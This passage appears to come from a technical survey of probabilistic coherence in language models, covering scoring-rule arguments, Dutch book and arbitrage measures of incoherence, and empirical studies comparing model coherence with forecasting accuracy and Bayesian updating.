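The pair (0.55, 0.45) has a lower error than the model's answers in both cases. On a graph, it is the nearest point to (0.6, 0.5) on the line of coherent pairs. The path between the two points meets that line at a right angle, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance to either end of the line, (1, 0) or (0, 1), falls by the square of the path's length, which is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005.

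Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that this works for any number of events and any continuous proper scoring rule. For every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast gets a lower penalty in every possible case, and no other forecast does at least as well as a coherent one in every case. Like the example, their proof moves the incoherent forecast to the nearest coherent point, but it uses a more general notion of distance. It assumes that the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for each event; Pettigrew and Nielsen later proved the result without that assumption.

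The argument depends on the restriction to proper scoring rules. If the penalty were the unsquared gap between credence and truth, (0.6, 0.5) would have an error of 0.9 if A is true and 1.1 if it is false. The coherent pair (0.55, 0.45) would have the same errors, and no coherent pair would do better in both cases. The argument therefore needs a reason to reject this measure. Predd and colleagues give the usual one, that it rewards forecasters for misreporting their credences. A forecaster whose real credence is 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.48 if she reports it, but only 0.47 if she reports 0.65.

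In 2009, Joyce offered another reason to require a proper measure, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) summarises. Under an improper measure, someone with certain coherent credences would expect a different set to do at least as well, so switching could never be irrational. But Joyce argued that for any coherent set, some possible evidence would make it the only reasonable one to have. Critics have questioned this claim, which is hard to accept for anyone who doubts that evidence ever settles a credence exactly.

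A different objection, by Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson, concerns evidence. Suppose the model's evidence is that A has an objective chance of 0.6, as with a biased coin. The coherent pairs that have a smaller error than (0.6, 0.5) whether A is true or false all put A at about 0.55, so adopting any of them would mean ignoring the known chance. The pair that matches the chance, (0.6, 0.4), has a larger error than the model's answers if A is false. The objection shows that the theorem doesn't determine which numbers the model should adopt, but it is a poor defence of the original answers, because evidence that A has a chance of 0.6 is also evidence that not-A has a chance of 0.4.

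The argument also assumes that credences don't affect the events they are about. Suppose a widely used model's forecast of a bank run could help cause one. A rival forecast with a lower error whether or not a run happens might not have a lower error in practice, because issuing it could change whether a run happens. Joyce and Pettigrew both accept that the simple form of the argument fails in such situations.

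For language models, the accuracy argument has a clear advantage over the Dutch book because it doesn't require anyone to bet, or even the model to have beliefs. Whatever produced the answers 0.6 and 0.5, a person who reads them as estimates could replace them with numbers that are certain to be closer to the truth. But correcting them to (0.55, 0.45) lowers the error by only 0.005, whether or not A is true. If A is true, the model's original error is 0.41, while a well-informed forecaster who said (0.95, 0.05) would have an error of 0.005. A coherent forecaster who said (0.05, 0.95) would have an error of about 1.8, far worse than the incoherent model's.

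### How large is the incoherence?

No model's answers will be perfectly coherent if they vary even slightly from one run to the next, so a tester needs a measure of degree. Andrews proposes the size of the best possible Dutch book. A bettor chooses a stake for each statement, positive to bet on it and negative to bet against it, with the sizes of the stakes adding up to no more than 1. For each choice of stakes there is some outcome in which the profit is lowest. The score is the highest value that the bettor can give to this lowest profit. In symbols, with *b*ᵢ for the stake on statement *i*, *p*ᵢ for the model's probability, and *t*ᵢ equal to 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false:

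score = max over stakes of [ min over outcomes of Σ *b*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) ], where Σ|*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1

This is a linear programme, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. In the example the best stakes are −0.5 on each statement. If A is true, the bettor loses 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 on A and gains 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on not-A. If A is false, the bettor gains 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 on A and loses 0.25 on not-A. The profit is 0.05 either way, which is the 10-cent loss from before divided by the $2 of stakes. Uneven stakes would lower the worst-case profit. With −0.6 on A and −0.4 on not-A, the bettor would make 0.16 if A is false but lose 0.04 if it is true.

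De Finetti's theorem implies that the score is zero exactly when the answers are coherent. The calculation can cover any number of related statements at once, but it has to consider every possible combination of outcomes. Twenty logically independent events have more than a million combinations.

Paleka and colleagues also measure a guaranteed profit, but they calculate it against a hypothetical *logarithmic market maker*, which starts from the model's probabilities and moves its prices as people trade. A bookmaker who never changed prices could lose an unlimited amount to someone who kept repeating the same trade. With the market maker, a trader who moves the price of a statement from *p* to *q* earns ln *q* − ln *p* if the statement is true and ln(1 − *q*) − ln(1 − *p*) if it is false.

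Suppose the trader moves the price of A from 0.6 to *q*, and the price of not-A from 0.5 to 1 − *q*. The total profit is:

- 2 ln *q* − ln 0.6 − ln 0.5 if A is true;
- 2 ln(1 − *q*) − ln 0.4 − ln 0.5 if A is false.

Raising *q* increases the first amount and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is largest when they are equal. This happens at *q* ≈ 0.5505, where the trader earns about 0.010 in either case. Solving the same equation for any probabilities *a* for A and *b* for not-A gives the general formula:

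arbitrage score = −2 ln( √(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*) )

If the answers are coherent, *b* equals 1 − *a*, so the two square roots add up to 1 and the score is zero. Paleka and colleagues derive similar formulas for the paraphrase and conditional checks and use numerical methods for most of the others. All the scores are profits, so a tester can add them across checks.

The trader's profit is also the amount by which the new prices score better than the model's own under the logarithmic scoring rule, which is also proper. The arbitrage score therefore measures both the guaranteed profit from a Dutch book and the largest guaranteed improvement in accuracy, using logarithmic scores instead of squared errors.

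That substitution makes a large difference near 0 and 1. Compare the running example with a model that gives A a probability of 0.89 and not-A a probability of 0.01:

| | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.89 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the probabilities | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Sure loss per unit staked | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Guaranteed reduction in squared error | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Arbitrage score | 0.010 | 0.057 |

Both sums miss 1 by 0.1, so the first two measures treat the errors as equal. The arbitrage score doesn't, because the answers in the second pair differ by a much larger ratio on the chance that A is false. The first pair implies chances of 40% and 50%, while the second implies 11% and 1%, an elevenfold difference. If A is the statement that a dam will last the year, the second conflict would matter far more than the first to someone pricing insurance.

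The logarithmic measure is thus better suited to rare disasters, but it can also count rounding as incoherence. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed at a score of 0.01 or more, which they chose to match probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event A and its opposite, not-A. By their formula, a model that answers 100% for A and 1% for not-A also narrowly fails, although it may only have rounded up from 99.5% and 0.5%. The measure is much less sensitive in the middle of the scale, where answers of 0.5 and 0.51 score only 0.0001. The small variations that Filbry and colleagues counted as failures therefore fall below the threshold.

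### Tests that need no answer key

De Finetti's result is a *representation theorem*, a proof that behaviour obeys certain rules if and only if some probability function, utility function or both would produce it. Andrews uses both directions of the "if and only if" to argue that such theorems are a good basis for evaluating language models.

The test needs no answer key because answers that match a probability function must obey the rules of probability, so a violation proves that no such function matches them. A tester can be sure of the logical relations between events by building the events from basic possibilities, such as the combinations of rain and sun in Boston and New York. This avoids the trouble Filbry and colleagues had with pairs of news questions that were not quite opposites.

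The test is also complete. If the score is zero, some probability function fits all the answers. That function obeys every law of probability, so the answers do too, and no other test of the same answers could show them to be incoherent.

A list of separate checks offers no such guarantee. Suppose a model gives each of three events a probability of 0.5, and gives each pair of them a probability of 0 of happening together. Any two of the events pass every check, since two events that exclude each other can each have a probability of 0.5. But three such events can't, because their probabilities would add up to 1.5. A bookmaker could sell the model a $1 bet on each event for a total of $1.50, and get it to promise, for no payment, $1 for every pair that happens. The model would lose at least 50 cents whatever happened. The linear programme would detect this incoherence, but checking the events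 two at a time would not.

Andrews makes the same case for choices, using theorems about spending under a budget and investment under uncertainty. He also suggests using the scores as penalties in training, since they fall gradually to zero as the answers become more coherent, and nobody has to decide which probabilities the model should have. Because the scores don't depend on that decision, he regards them as a supplement to other training signals.

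The completeness is also limited to the answers that the tester has collected. If the tester asks only about A and the model outputs 0.6, it gets a perfect score of zero, because any number from 0 to 1 fits some probability function (unless A is a logical truth or a contradiction). The same is true of any number of events with no logical connection between them. The conflict in the example appears only when the tester also asks about not-A, so a score of zero is informative only if the questions gave the model a real chance to contradict itself.

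## Coherence in tested models and its relation to accuracy

Early tests found that language models break the laws of probability in much the same way as people. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA 2 about 24 pairs of events. Half of the pairs concerned the weather in England on a random day in 2025, such as "rainy" and "cold". The rest concerned politics and society, such as cities banning fossil-fuel vehicles and electric cars making up a third of new cars. For each pair, the researchers asked separately about A, B and combinations of the two, and put the answers into sums that have to equal zero if the answers are coherent. Two examples are:

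- P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)
- P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

The error depended on the balance of plus and minus terms. Sums with equal numbers of each, like the upper one, averaged near zero. Sums with one extra plus, like the lower one, came out too high, and sums with two extra pluses were about twice as far off. People's answers show the same pattern. The larger models had smaller errors, but none was fully coherent.

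Zhu and Griffiths explain this with the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgment. In this theory, a person asked about the chance of rain recalls a small sample of days and counts the wet ones. Because a small sample is unreliable, she then adjusts the result towards one half. If her underlying probability is θ, the sample has *N* days and β is the strength of the adjustment, her average answer is (*N*θ + β)/(*N* + 2β). With ten days and β = 1, an underlying 0.3 becomes 4/12, or 0.33, and an underlying 0.9 becomes 10/12, or 0.83. The adjustment adds the same constant, here 1/12, to every answer. A sum that should equal zero therefore comes out 1/12 too high if it adds one more probability than it subtracts, even when the underlying probabilities are coherent.

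The evidence for sampling in language models is thin. A rival to the Bayesian Sampler, in which noise corrupts the samples, fits the answers equally well. Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Bayesian Sampler because some researchers regard next-word prediction as an implicit form of Bayesian inference. But any habit of hedging towards the middle could also explain the pattern, since a forecaster who says 0.5 to everything produces it in an extreme form. Hedging moves the probabilities of A and not-A by equal amounts in opposite directions, so their sum should still be 1 on average. It therefore doesn't explain later tests, which found models whose sums differ from 1 on average.

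### Total probability in seven recent models

LawZero, a research organisation, is developing a "Scientist AI" that is meant to predict rather than act. Training penalises the system if the probabilities it assigns to possible explanations of the evidence conflict with one another. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether ordinary models already have this consistency.

In one of his problems, three news sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close. The prompt states how often such claims are true, how reliable careful and careless sources are, and how some of the sources' past reports turned out. It doesn't state whether one of the sources, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful. In separate conversations, the model gives the probability that the plant will close, the probabilities that the Gazette is careful and that it is careless, and the probability of closure in each case.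 The correct answers satisfy the law of total probability:

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

A coherent model's direct answer equals the answer calculated from its component estimates, even if both are wrong. Potash measures the gap between them, the *residual*, in log-odds. If a model put the chance of closure at 0.35 but its component estimates implied 0.307, the residual would be about 0.2. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 corresponds to about 2.5 percentage points.

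A residual may only reflect sensitivity to wording, so Potash asked some of the questions in three ways ("What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that"). If a problem's residuals under the three wordings are 0.4, −0.4 and 0, they average zero, which suggests noise. If all three are 0.4, the average is also 0.4, which suggests a real conflict between the model's judgments. Averaging three wordings still leaves a third of the noise variance. To remove it, Potash squares each problem's average residual, takes the mean across problems, subtracts that third and takes the square root. He calls the result the *persistent* residual.

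| Model | Mean residual | Rewording noise | Persistent residual | Correlation of residual with error | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08* | 0.62 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27* | 0.53 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28* | 0.49 | 4,400 |
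| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35* | 0.40 | 1,100 |

An asterisk means the 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The noise and persistent columns are based on fewer problems than the mean residuals, and their intervals are wide.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent. On the probability scale, their direct answers differed from their own calculated ones by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Gemini and GLM had the same mean residual. When the wording changed, GLM's residuals mostly scattered around zero, so averaging several answers would remove much of its incoherence. Gemini's tended to stay away from zero, so asking again would not help. DeepSeek was almost exact on most problems and consistently off on a few. The persistent errors varied in size and direction from problem to problem, so a user couldn't remove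 them by adding a fixed correction to a model's answers.

Models did best when the task was a plain calculation. On the simplest problems that stated every number, no model's mean residual exceeded 0.055. The largest residuals came from problems that described reliability in words such as "usually" and asked about a claim made up of several smaller ones. On those problems, Gemini averaged 0.64 and Haiku 0.80, compared with 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

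Models that reasoned at greater length were not more coherent. The two most coherent models wrote the least before answering, and DeepSeek, which wrote about 40 times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol, came third. Those models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared the three wordings of the same problem within each model. A model's answers were neither more nor less coherent on wordings that led it to reason more. All seven models did some reasoning, so the result does not show how switching reasoning off would affect coherence.

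### Large residuals as a warning of error

Every problem had a known correct probability, so Potash could also check accuracy. Within each model, problems with larger residuals tended to have larger errors in the direct answer. The rank correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.62, where 1 means the orderings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The average error was two to five times as large when the residual was above 0.5 as when it was below 0.1.

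Part of this relation is mechanical, because the residual is the distance between two estimates of the same number. If the estimates are 0.6 apart, at least one must be wrong by 0.3 or more. Both can still be badly wrong when the residual is small, because they may err by similar amounts in the same direction. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were 0.34 from the truth on average, four times its mean residual. Some of that distance is an artefact of the problems described in words, where the "truth" depended on a hidden number assigned to a word such as "usually".

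The warning also doesn't show which estimate to trust. When a model's two estimates were more than 0.5 apart, the one calculated from the parts was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini and 28% of the time for Haiku. Across all the problems, every model's calculated estimate was closer less than half the time. A large residual is therefore a good reason to check the answer, but not to replace it with the calculated one.

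### Success and failure as separate questions

In Potash's test, the probabilities that a source was careful and that it was careless typically summed to within 0.02 of 1. Models do much worse on this rule when the prompt gives them little to calculate with. For *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) wrote 60 short scenarios without statistics, such as someone taking an exam, and asked 16 models separately for the percentage chance of success and of failure. Their score is the sum of the two answers minus 100, so a coherent model scores zero.

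All 16 models' average scores differed significantly from zero. Fourteen were positive, from +4.2 for Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), had negative scores. Across six languages, scores varied far more between models than between languages. When a scenario stated a base rate, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, every model repeated it and the bias disappeared.

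A positive score shows that the model overrates whichever outcome the question names. GPT-5.4-mini, which scored +13.1, gave success about 57% on average and failure about 56%. Cho and Koshiyama call positive scores optimistic and negative ones pessimistic, but the score can't support those labels because the probabilities of success and failure count equally in it. A model that gives success 80% and failure 30% scores +10, as does one that gives success 30% and failure 80%. A model that gives every venture a 95% chance of success and a 5% chance of failure scores zero. Their opening example, a startup with a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, scores −15 and would count as pessimistic.

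The score also changes with *post-training*, the stage that turns a network trained only to predict text into a chatbot. Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven models before and after it:

| Models | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Five Qwen models (Alibaba) | −5.6 to −16.2 |
| Four Llama models (Meta) | +15.2 to +40.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B (Google) | +53.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | −2.8 |

They suggest that Qwen's developers rewarded truthfulness more and Llama's rewarded helpfulness more, but they have not tested this. Post-training did not reliably make the models more coherent. It moved the average score closer to zero in five of the eleven cases and further away in six. Qwen3-14B went from +16.1 to −0.1, while Qwen3-4B went from +0.4 to −15.5. An average near zero does not guarantee coherence, because positive and negative errors on different scenarios cancel out. Before post-training, some models also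 often failed to give a usable answer, and the Mistral model gave one only 11% of the time.

The direction of the error can even depend on whether a researcher uses the model's token probabilities or the probabilities it writes out. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) used 160 problems in which exactly one of three labels applies. In most of them, the labels state whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers asked Qwen3.8-27B, with its reasoning mode off, whether each label applied and whether it did not. The probabilities it assigned to the token "yes" for the two questions added up to 0.74 on average rather than 1, while the probabilities it wrote out added up to 1.05. By its token probabilities, the model answered "no" to both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

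Li and his colleagues found smaller errors in Jev, a model the company TypeSafe built to return probabilities instead of text. The sum of its probabilities for a label and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. But when it judged the three labels one at a time, its probabilities added up to 1.14. Hedging towards one half would explain both that excess and why Jev's probabilities were too low for statements that one of two labels applies. It doesn't explain why Jev's probabilities for "the label is not X" were about right on average.

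### A coherent forecaster who is wrong about everything

The tests above show that models differ in coherence, but they do not show that more coherent models are more accurate. Suppose a forecaster pictures one possible future in full detail, in which a Republican wins the next US presidential election, inflation rises and a certain merger fails. She gives a probability of 1 to every statement that is true in that future and 0 to every other. Her probabilities are coherent even if that future never happens.

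Suppose a forecaster imagines a future in which the Democrat loses, inflation doesn't fall and the merger fails. She gives probability 1 to everything that happens in that future and 0 to everything else. Her answers obey every law of probability because they describe a way that things could turn out. For example, her probabilities for A and not-A always add up to 1, and she gives "A and B" a probability of 1 only when she gives 1 to both A and B. But if the Democrat wins, inflation falls and the merger succeeds, she gets the worst possible Brier score, 1, on all three questions. Paleka and colleagues treat the real outcomes as a forecaster of the same kind, one that gives 1 to whatever actually happens and 0 to the rest, so a perfect forecaster and one who is always wrong can get the same score on a coherence test.

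In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, the psychologists Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig point out that someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS is coherent if they also give a 1% chance that it does. Similar doubts within the South African government delayed HIV treatment and led to an estimated 330,000 deaths.

None of this contradicts Joyce's theorem that, for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth, though other coherent sets may be further from it.

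### Which checks went with better forecasts

Coherence could still correlate with accuracy in practice. Paleka and colleagues tested this with forecasters based on eight models from 2024, some of which wrote out their reasoning before answering. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 generated from news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. They calculated each forecaster's Brier score and its arbitrage score on each of their ten checks.

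The table shows how strongly the two were correlated. A positive number means that the less coherent forecasters also made worse forecasts.

| Check | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B" equals A times B given A | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| "A or B" equals A plus "B and not A" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Limits on "A and B" | 0.68 | 0.54 |
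| A and not-A sum to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Limits on "A or B" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Scores on the conditional checks tracked forecasting accuracy best. Scores on the negation check tracked it reasonably well on one set of questions, but on the other set, forecasters with better negation scores made slightly worse forecasts.

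The forecaster that answers 50% to everything helps to explain the difference. It fails only the checks in the top three rows, which also have the highest correlations on the news questions. A weak model that stays close to 50% because it has little relevant information will look coherent on most of the checks. It can't pass the conditional checks this way, because they require some information about how one event affects the probability of another. The pattern is weaker on the forecasting-site questions, where the third row has a correlation of only 0.20.

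Some of the correlation probably reflects general ability, since more capable models may be both more coherent and better informed. The models' error rates on a standard general-knowledge exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the figures for all ten checks together. Only the conditional checks were clearly more informative than the exam. With so few forecasters, the exact numbers may not hold for other models.

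Potash compared a model's answers with one another, which shows which answers to doubt, while the correlations from Paleka and colleagues compare whole forecasters and so bear on which forecaster to use. A check could be useful for one of these purposes and poor for the other.

### Why repairing the forecasts did not help

If incoherent forecasters tend to be less accurate, making a forecaster more coherent might improve its accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini. To answer a question about A, their system also asked about not-A, found the coherent pair of probabilities that a trader would use to exploit the two answers, and returned the new probability for A. For example, answers of 0.6 for A and 0.5 for not-A give a repaired forecast of about 0.55 for A. They also applied the procedure to its own output, up to four levels deep, and tried versions that used paraphrases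 and the law of total probability.

The repaired forecasts became more coherent on the checks used to repair them, with the largest gains for negation. They did not reliably become more coherent on other checks or more accurate. Making the forecasts for A and not-A consistent with each other does not make the forecast for A consistent with the forecast for another event B. Even on a single check, the repair can leave a conflict. Suppose the forecast for a question is 0.5, the forecast for a paraphrase is 0.6, and the forecast for a paraphrase of that paraphrase is 0.7. Repairing the first two forecasts against their own paraphrases gives about 0.55 and 0.65, which still disagree.

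The lack of any gain in accuracy is compatible with the theorem that some coherent pair is always closer to the truth, because the theorem concerns the total error on A and not-A, while the benchmark scores only the answer to A. If A is true, moving from 0.6 to 0.55 makes that answer worse, and the benchmark doesn't count the slightly larger improvement on not-A. The procedure also adds no information about the event. It works like averaging two opinions from the same source, which helps only if their errors partly cancel out.

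Andrews suggests that developers could use measures of incoherence as penalties in training. But a model could lower the penalty by learning to pass the particular checks without learning anything about the world. Paleka and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest that a second system could search for new questions on which the model is likely to contradict itself.

### Training on what happened

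In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model to be accurate and then measured whether it had become more coherent. From about 250,000 news articles, they generated about 52,000 open-ended questions with known answers, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by a certain date. They used these and 2,000 yes-or-no questions to train Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B model. For the open-ended questions, the reward combined the answer's correctness with a version of the Brier score. They did not reward coherence or correct Bayesian calculation.

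The trained model became more accurate and better calibrated, and its forecasts were competitive with those of much larger models. It also became somewhat more coherent on Paleka and colleagues' checks, applied to questions about events up to 2028. Its average arbitrage score fell by 15%, from 0.031 to 0.026. A second measure, which compares a model's deviations with the random error of a coherent forecaster who estimates probabilities by sampling, fell by only 4%. The paper's main text gives improvements of 44% and 19%, but its check-by-check results don't support those figures.

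The gains were uneven. The arbitrage score fell by 75% for the limits on the probability of "A and B", but by only 15% for the conditional check that best tracked accuracy in Paleka and colleagues' experiment. For negation it worsened, rising 46% from 0.043 to 0.063, roughly the score of a model that gives both A and not-A a probability of 62%. One possible reason is that few of the training questions had yes-or-no answers. The reward also applied to one question at a time, so it never penalised a mismatch between a question and its opposite.

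Training on outcomes thus had a small effect on coherence in this one model, while repairing coherence had no reliable effect on accuracy. There is a logical reason to expect this asymmetry, since forecasts that matched the correct probabilities exactly would have to be coherent, but coherent forecasts can still be as wrong as those of the forecaster with the imagined future. But the rise in negation errors shows that a model can become more accurate overall while getting worse at following one of the simplest laws of probability.

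### Does incoherence cost anything?

Arkes and colleagues argue that psychologists have been too quick to treat incoherence as irrational. They searched the literature for evidence that it makes people poorer, less healthy or less accurate, and found very little. None of 107 articles on money pumps and Dutch books showed anyone being exploited repeatedly. Of 1,036 articles on preference reversals, in which people rank options differently when asked in a different way, only four measured the resulting losses. In all four, trading against the participants soon reduced either the number of reversals or the losses from them. In one, the share of reversals fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds.

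Arkes and colleagues also asked about 1,000 researchers for examples. They received ten studies and thought only one worth a closer look, in which people placed hypothetical bets that broke the rule for "A and B". They acknowledge that a lack of evidence of harm does not show that there is none, since hardly anyone had looked for it.

Their only direct evidence on coherence and accuracy comes from Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), who surveyed 125 academics, nearly all of them economists, about a screening test for prostate cancer. The researchers checked whether each person's probabilities were consistent with Bayes' rule and how closely they matched the medical evidence. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

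Potash's correlations of 0.40 to 0.62 probably differ from this result because the mistakes were of different kinds. His prompts contained the evidence, so models mostly erred in using it, and faulty reasoning often produces conflicting answers. By contrast, an economist may reason flawlessly from false figures about a cancer test. Coherence checks should therefore be better at exposing bad reasoning than bad information, and a model that has learned a false statistic could pass all of them.

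Part of the argument is also weaker for language models than for people. The participants in the four studies learned from their losses, but a language model's weights stay fixed after training, so a loss in one conversation does not change its behaviour in the next unless its developers retrain it or give it a record of the loss. Anyone who found a profitable contradiction could therefore use it repeatedly. This is so far only a possibility, because the model studies estimate what a trader could win in theory, not what any user has lost.

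Arkes and colleagues accept that consistency is valuable where it serves some further goal, such as equal treatment in court. In an experiment with lawyers and law students, 45% of the professionals found a defendant guilty when the DNA evidence was expressed as conditional probabilities, but only 32% did when the same evidence was expressed as counts of people. Two defendants with identical evidence against them could therefore get different verdicts because their expert witnesses presented it differently.

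Software that acts on a model's probabilities can create the same unfairness. Suppose one insurer pays a claim if a model gives "the claim is valid" a probability above one half, and another refuses a claim if the model gives "the claim is not valid" a probability above one half. If the model's probabilities favour "no" for both statements, as Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities did in about 40% of Li and colleagues' pairs, the first insurer would refuse a customer's claim and the second would pay an identical one.

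## Updating by Bayes' rule

The laws of probability constrain an agent's credences at any one time, but not how those credences should change when evidence arrives. Suppose someone considering a used car has a credence of 0.2 that its gearbox is faulty. She hears a grinding noise on a test drive, and her credence jumps to 0.99. Her credences may be coherent both before and after the drive. Showing that the jump was too large therefore requires a rule that relates the new credence to the old one, and the standard one is Bayes' rule.

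### The rule in odds form

The *odds* on a statement are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) / P(evidence if it is false)

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose the buyer thinks a car with a faulty gearbox would make a grinding noise with probability 0.9, and a car with a good gearbox would make a similar noise with probability 0.3. The ratio is 3, so her odds should rise from 0.25 to 0.75, which is a credence of 0.75/1.75 ≈ 0.43. If her credence rises to 0.6 instead, her odds are 1.5, so she has multiplied them by 6 when the evidence warranted multiplying them by 3.

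Taking logarithms of the odds form of Bayes' rule turns its multiplication into addition. A likelihood ratio of 3 adds ln 3, or about 1.1, to the log-odds whatever the prior, which makes log-odds a convenient scale for comparing updates.

It's impossible to tell from a single wrong answer which part of the calculation failed. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model by the economist David Grether that raises the prior odds to a power α and the likelihood ratio to a power β. Under Bayes' rule, both powers equal 1. The buyer could have reached 0.6 by overreacting to the noise (α = 1, β = 1.63) or by giving her prior too little weight (α = 0.5, β = 1). To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to vary the prior and the evidence separately.

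Bayes' rule also requires the buyer's expected credence after the drive to equal her credence before it. Before the drive, her probability of hearing a noise is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. If she hears one, her credence in a fault should rise to 0.43, and if she doesn't, it should fall to 0.2 × 0.1 / 0.58 = 0.034. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.42 × 0.43 + 0.58 × 0.034 = 0.2, which is her prior. Mathematicians call this the *martingale property*. If she expected the drive to make her more confident of a fault, she would already have a reason to be more confident. A buyer who moves to 0.6 after a noise breaks the rule, since her expected posterior is 0.42 × 0.6 + 0.58 × 0.034 = 0.272.

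### A bookmaker with patience, and a forecast of error

The philosopher David Lewis extended the Dutch book argument to bets made at different times. Suppose a bookmaker knows that the buyer will move to 0.6 if she hears a noise. He can then proceed as follows:

1. Before the drive, he buys from her a $1 bet on a faulty gearbox, called off if there is no noise. Her price is 43 cents.
2. He also sells her a bet that pays 17 cents if there is a noise. Her price is 0.42 × 17, or about 7 cents.
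3. If there is a noise, he sells her a $1 bet on a faulty gearbox for 60 cents.

If there is no noise, the first bet is off and she has lost the 7 cents. If there is a noise, the payoffs of the two gearbox bets cancel out, but she loses 17 cents because she sold at 43 cents and bought at 60. The second bet pays back the 17 cents, so she is again down 7. The exact loss is 7.2 cents, equal to the gap between her expected posterior of 0.272 and her prior of 0.2.

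The main objection is that credences at different times need not agree. Christensen pointed out that a bookmaker could profit in the same way from a husband and wife with different opinions, and nobody thinks it irrational for a couple to disagree. The objection has less force for a language model, because "before" and "after" are usually two prompts to a network whose weights haven't changed, so its credences can't have changed in between. If the model gives a fault a probability of 0.43 when asked to suppose there was a noise, and 0.6 when told there was one, the case is close to Ramsey's example of a single bet valued differently under two descriptions.

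The accuracy argument, which Hilary Greaves and David Wallace published in 2006, compares posteriors by their expected error. Before the drive, the buyer thinks that if she hears a noise, the chance of a fault will be 3/7. Given that chance, the expected squared error is 0.245 for a posterior of 3/7 and 0.274 for a posterior of 0.6. Any proper scoring rule gives the same ranking, so she should plan to follow Bayes' rule.

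But the argument uses her credences from before the drive to assess the plan. If she hears the noise and ends up with a credence of 0.6 anyway, she has nothing to correct from her new point of view, because under a proper scoring rule anyone with a credence of 0.6 expects 0.6 to be the most accurate. The argument supports making the plan but does not explain why she must stick to it.

*Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) gives a more practical reason to care. It shows that a person with non-Bayesian beliefs can still make the best choices under one particular scheme of payoffs, but only Bayesian beliefs guarantee the best choices under every scheme. For example, a buyer whose credence rises only to 0.3, instead of the Bayesian 0.43, still acts correctly if she should reject the car at any credence above 0.5. If repairs are so expensive that she should reject it at anything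 above 0.35, she wrongly buys it. People ask language models for probabilities for many different purposes, so this reason applies fairly strongly to the models.

### The model's own numbers or a known answer

Researchers who test updating need a correct posterior to compare with the model's. They can ask the model for its prior and likelihoods and calculate the posterior from those, or they can set up a problem in which the prior and likelihoods are known.

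A model can pass the first kind of test and fail the second. Suppose repair records show that a third of cars like this one have a faulty gearbox. The correct prior odds are then 0.5, and the noise should raise them to 1.5, a probability of 0.6. Two models that both start from a prior of 0.2, with the same likelihoods as the buyer, would fare as follows:

| Stated posterior | Against the model's own numbers (0.43) | Against the known answer (0.6) |
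|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | Correct | Too low |
| 0.6 | Too high | Correct |

The model in the upper row reasoned faultlessly from a false prior. The other overreacted by just enough to make up for it.

Researchers can test whether a model's updated probability follows by Bayes' rule from its own stated prior and likelihoods. Like the coherence checks, this test needs no answer key, but a model with false beliefs can still pass it. Comparing the updated probability with a known correct answer can reveal those false beliefs. However, researchers often control the problem by giving every number in the prompt, which leaves the model little to do except arithmetic.

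### Small models move too little

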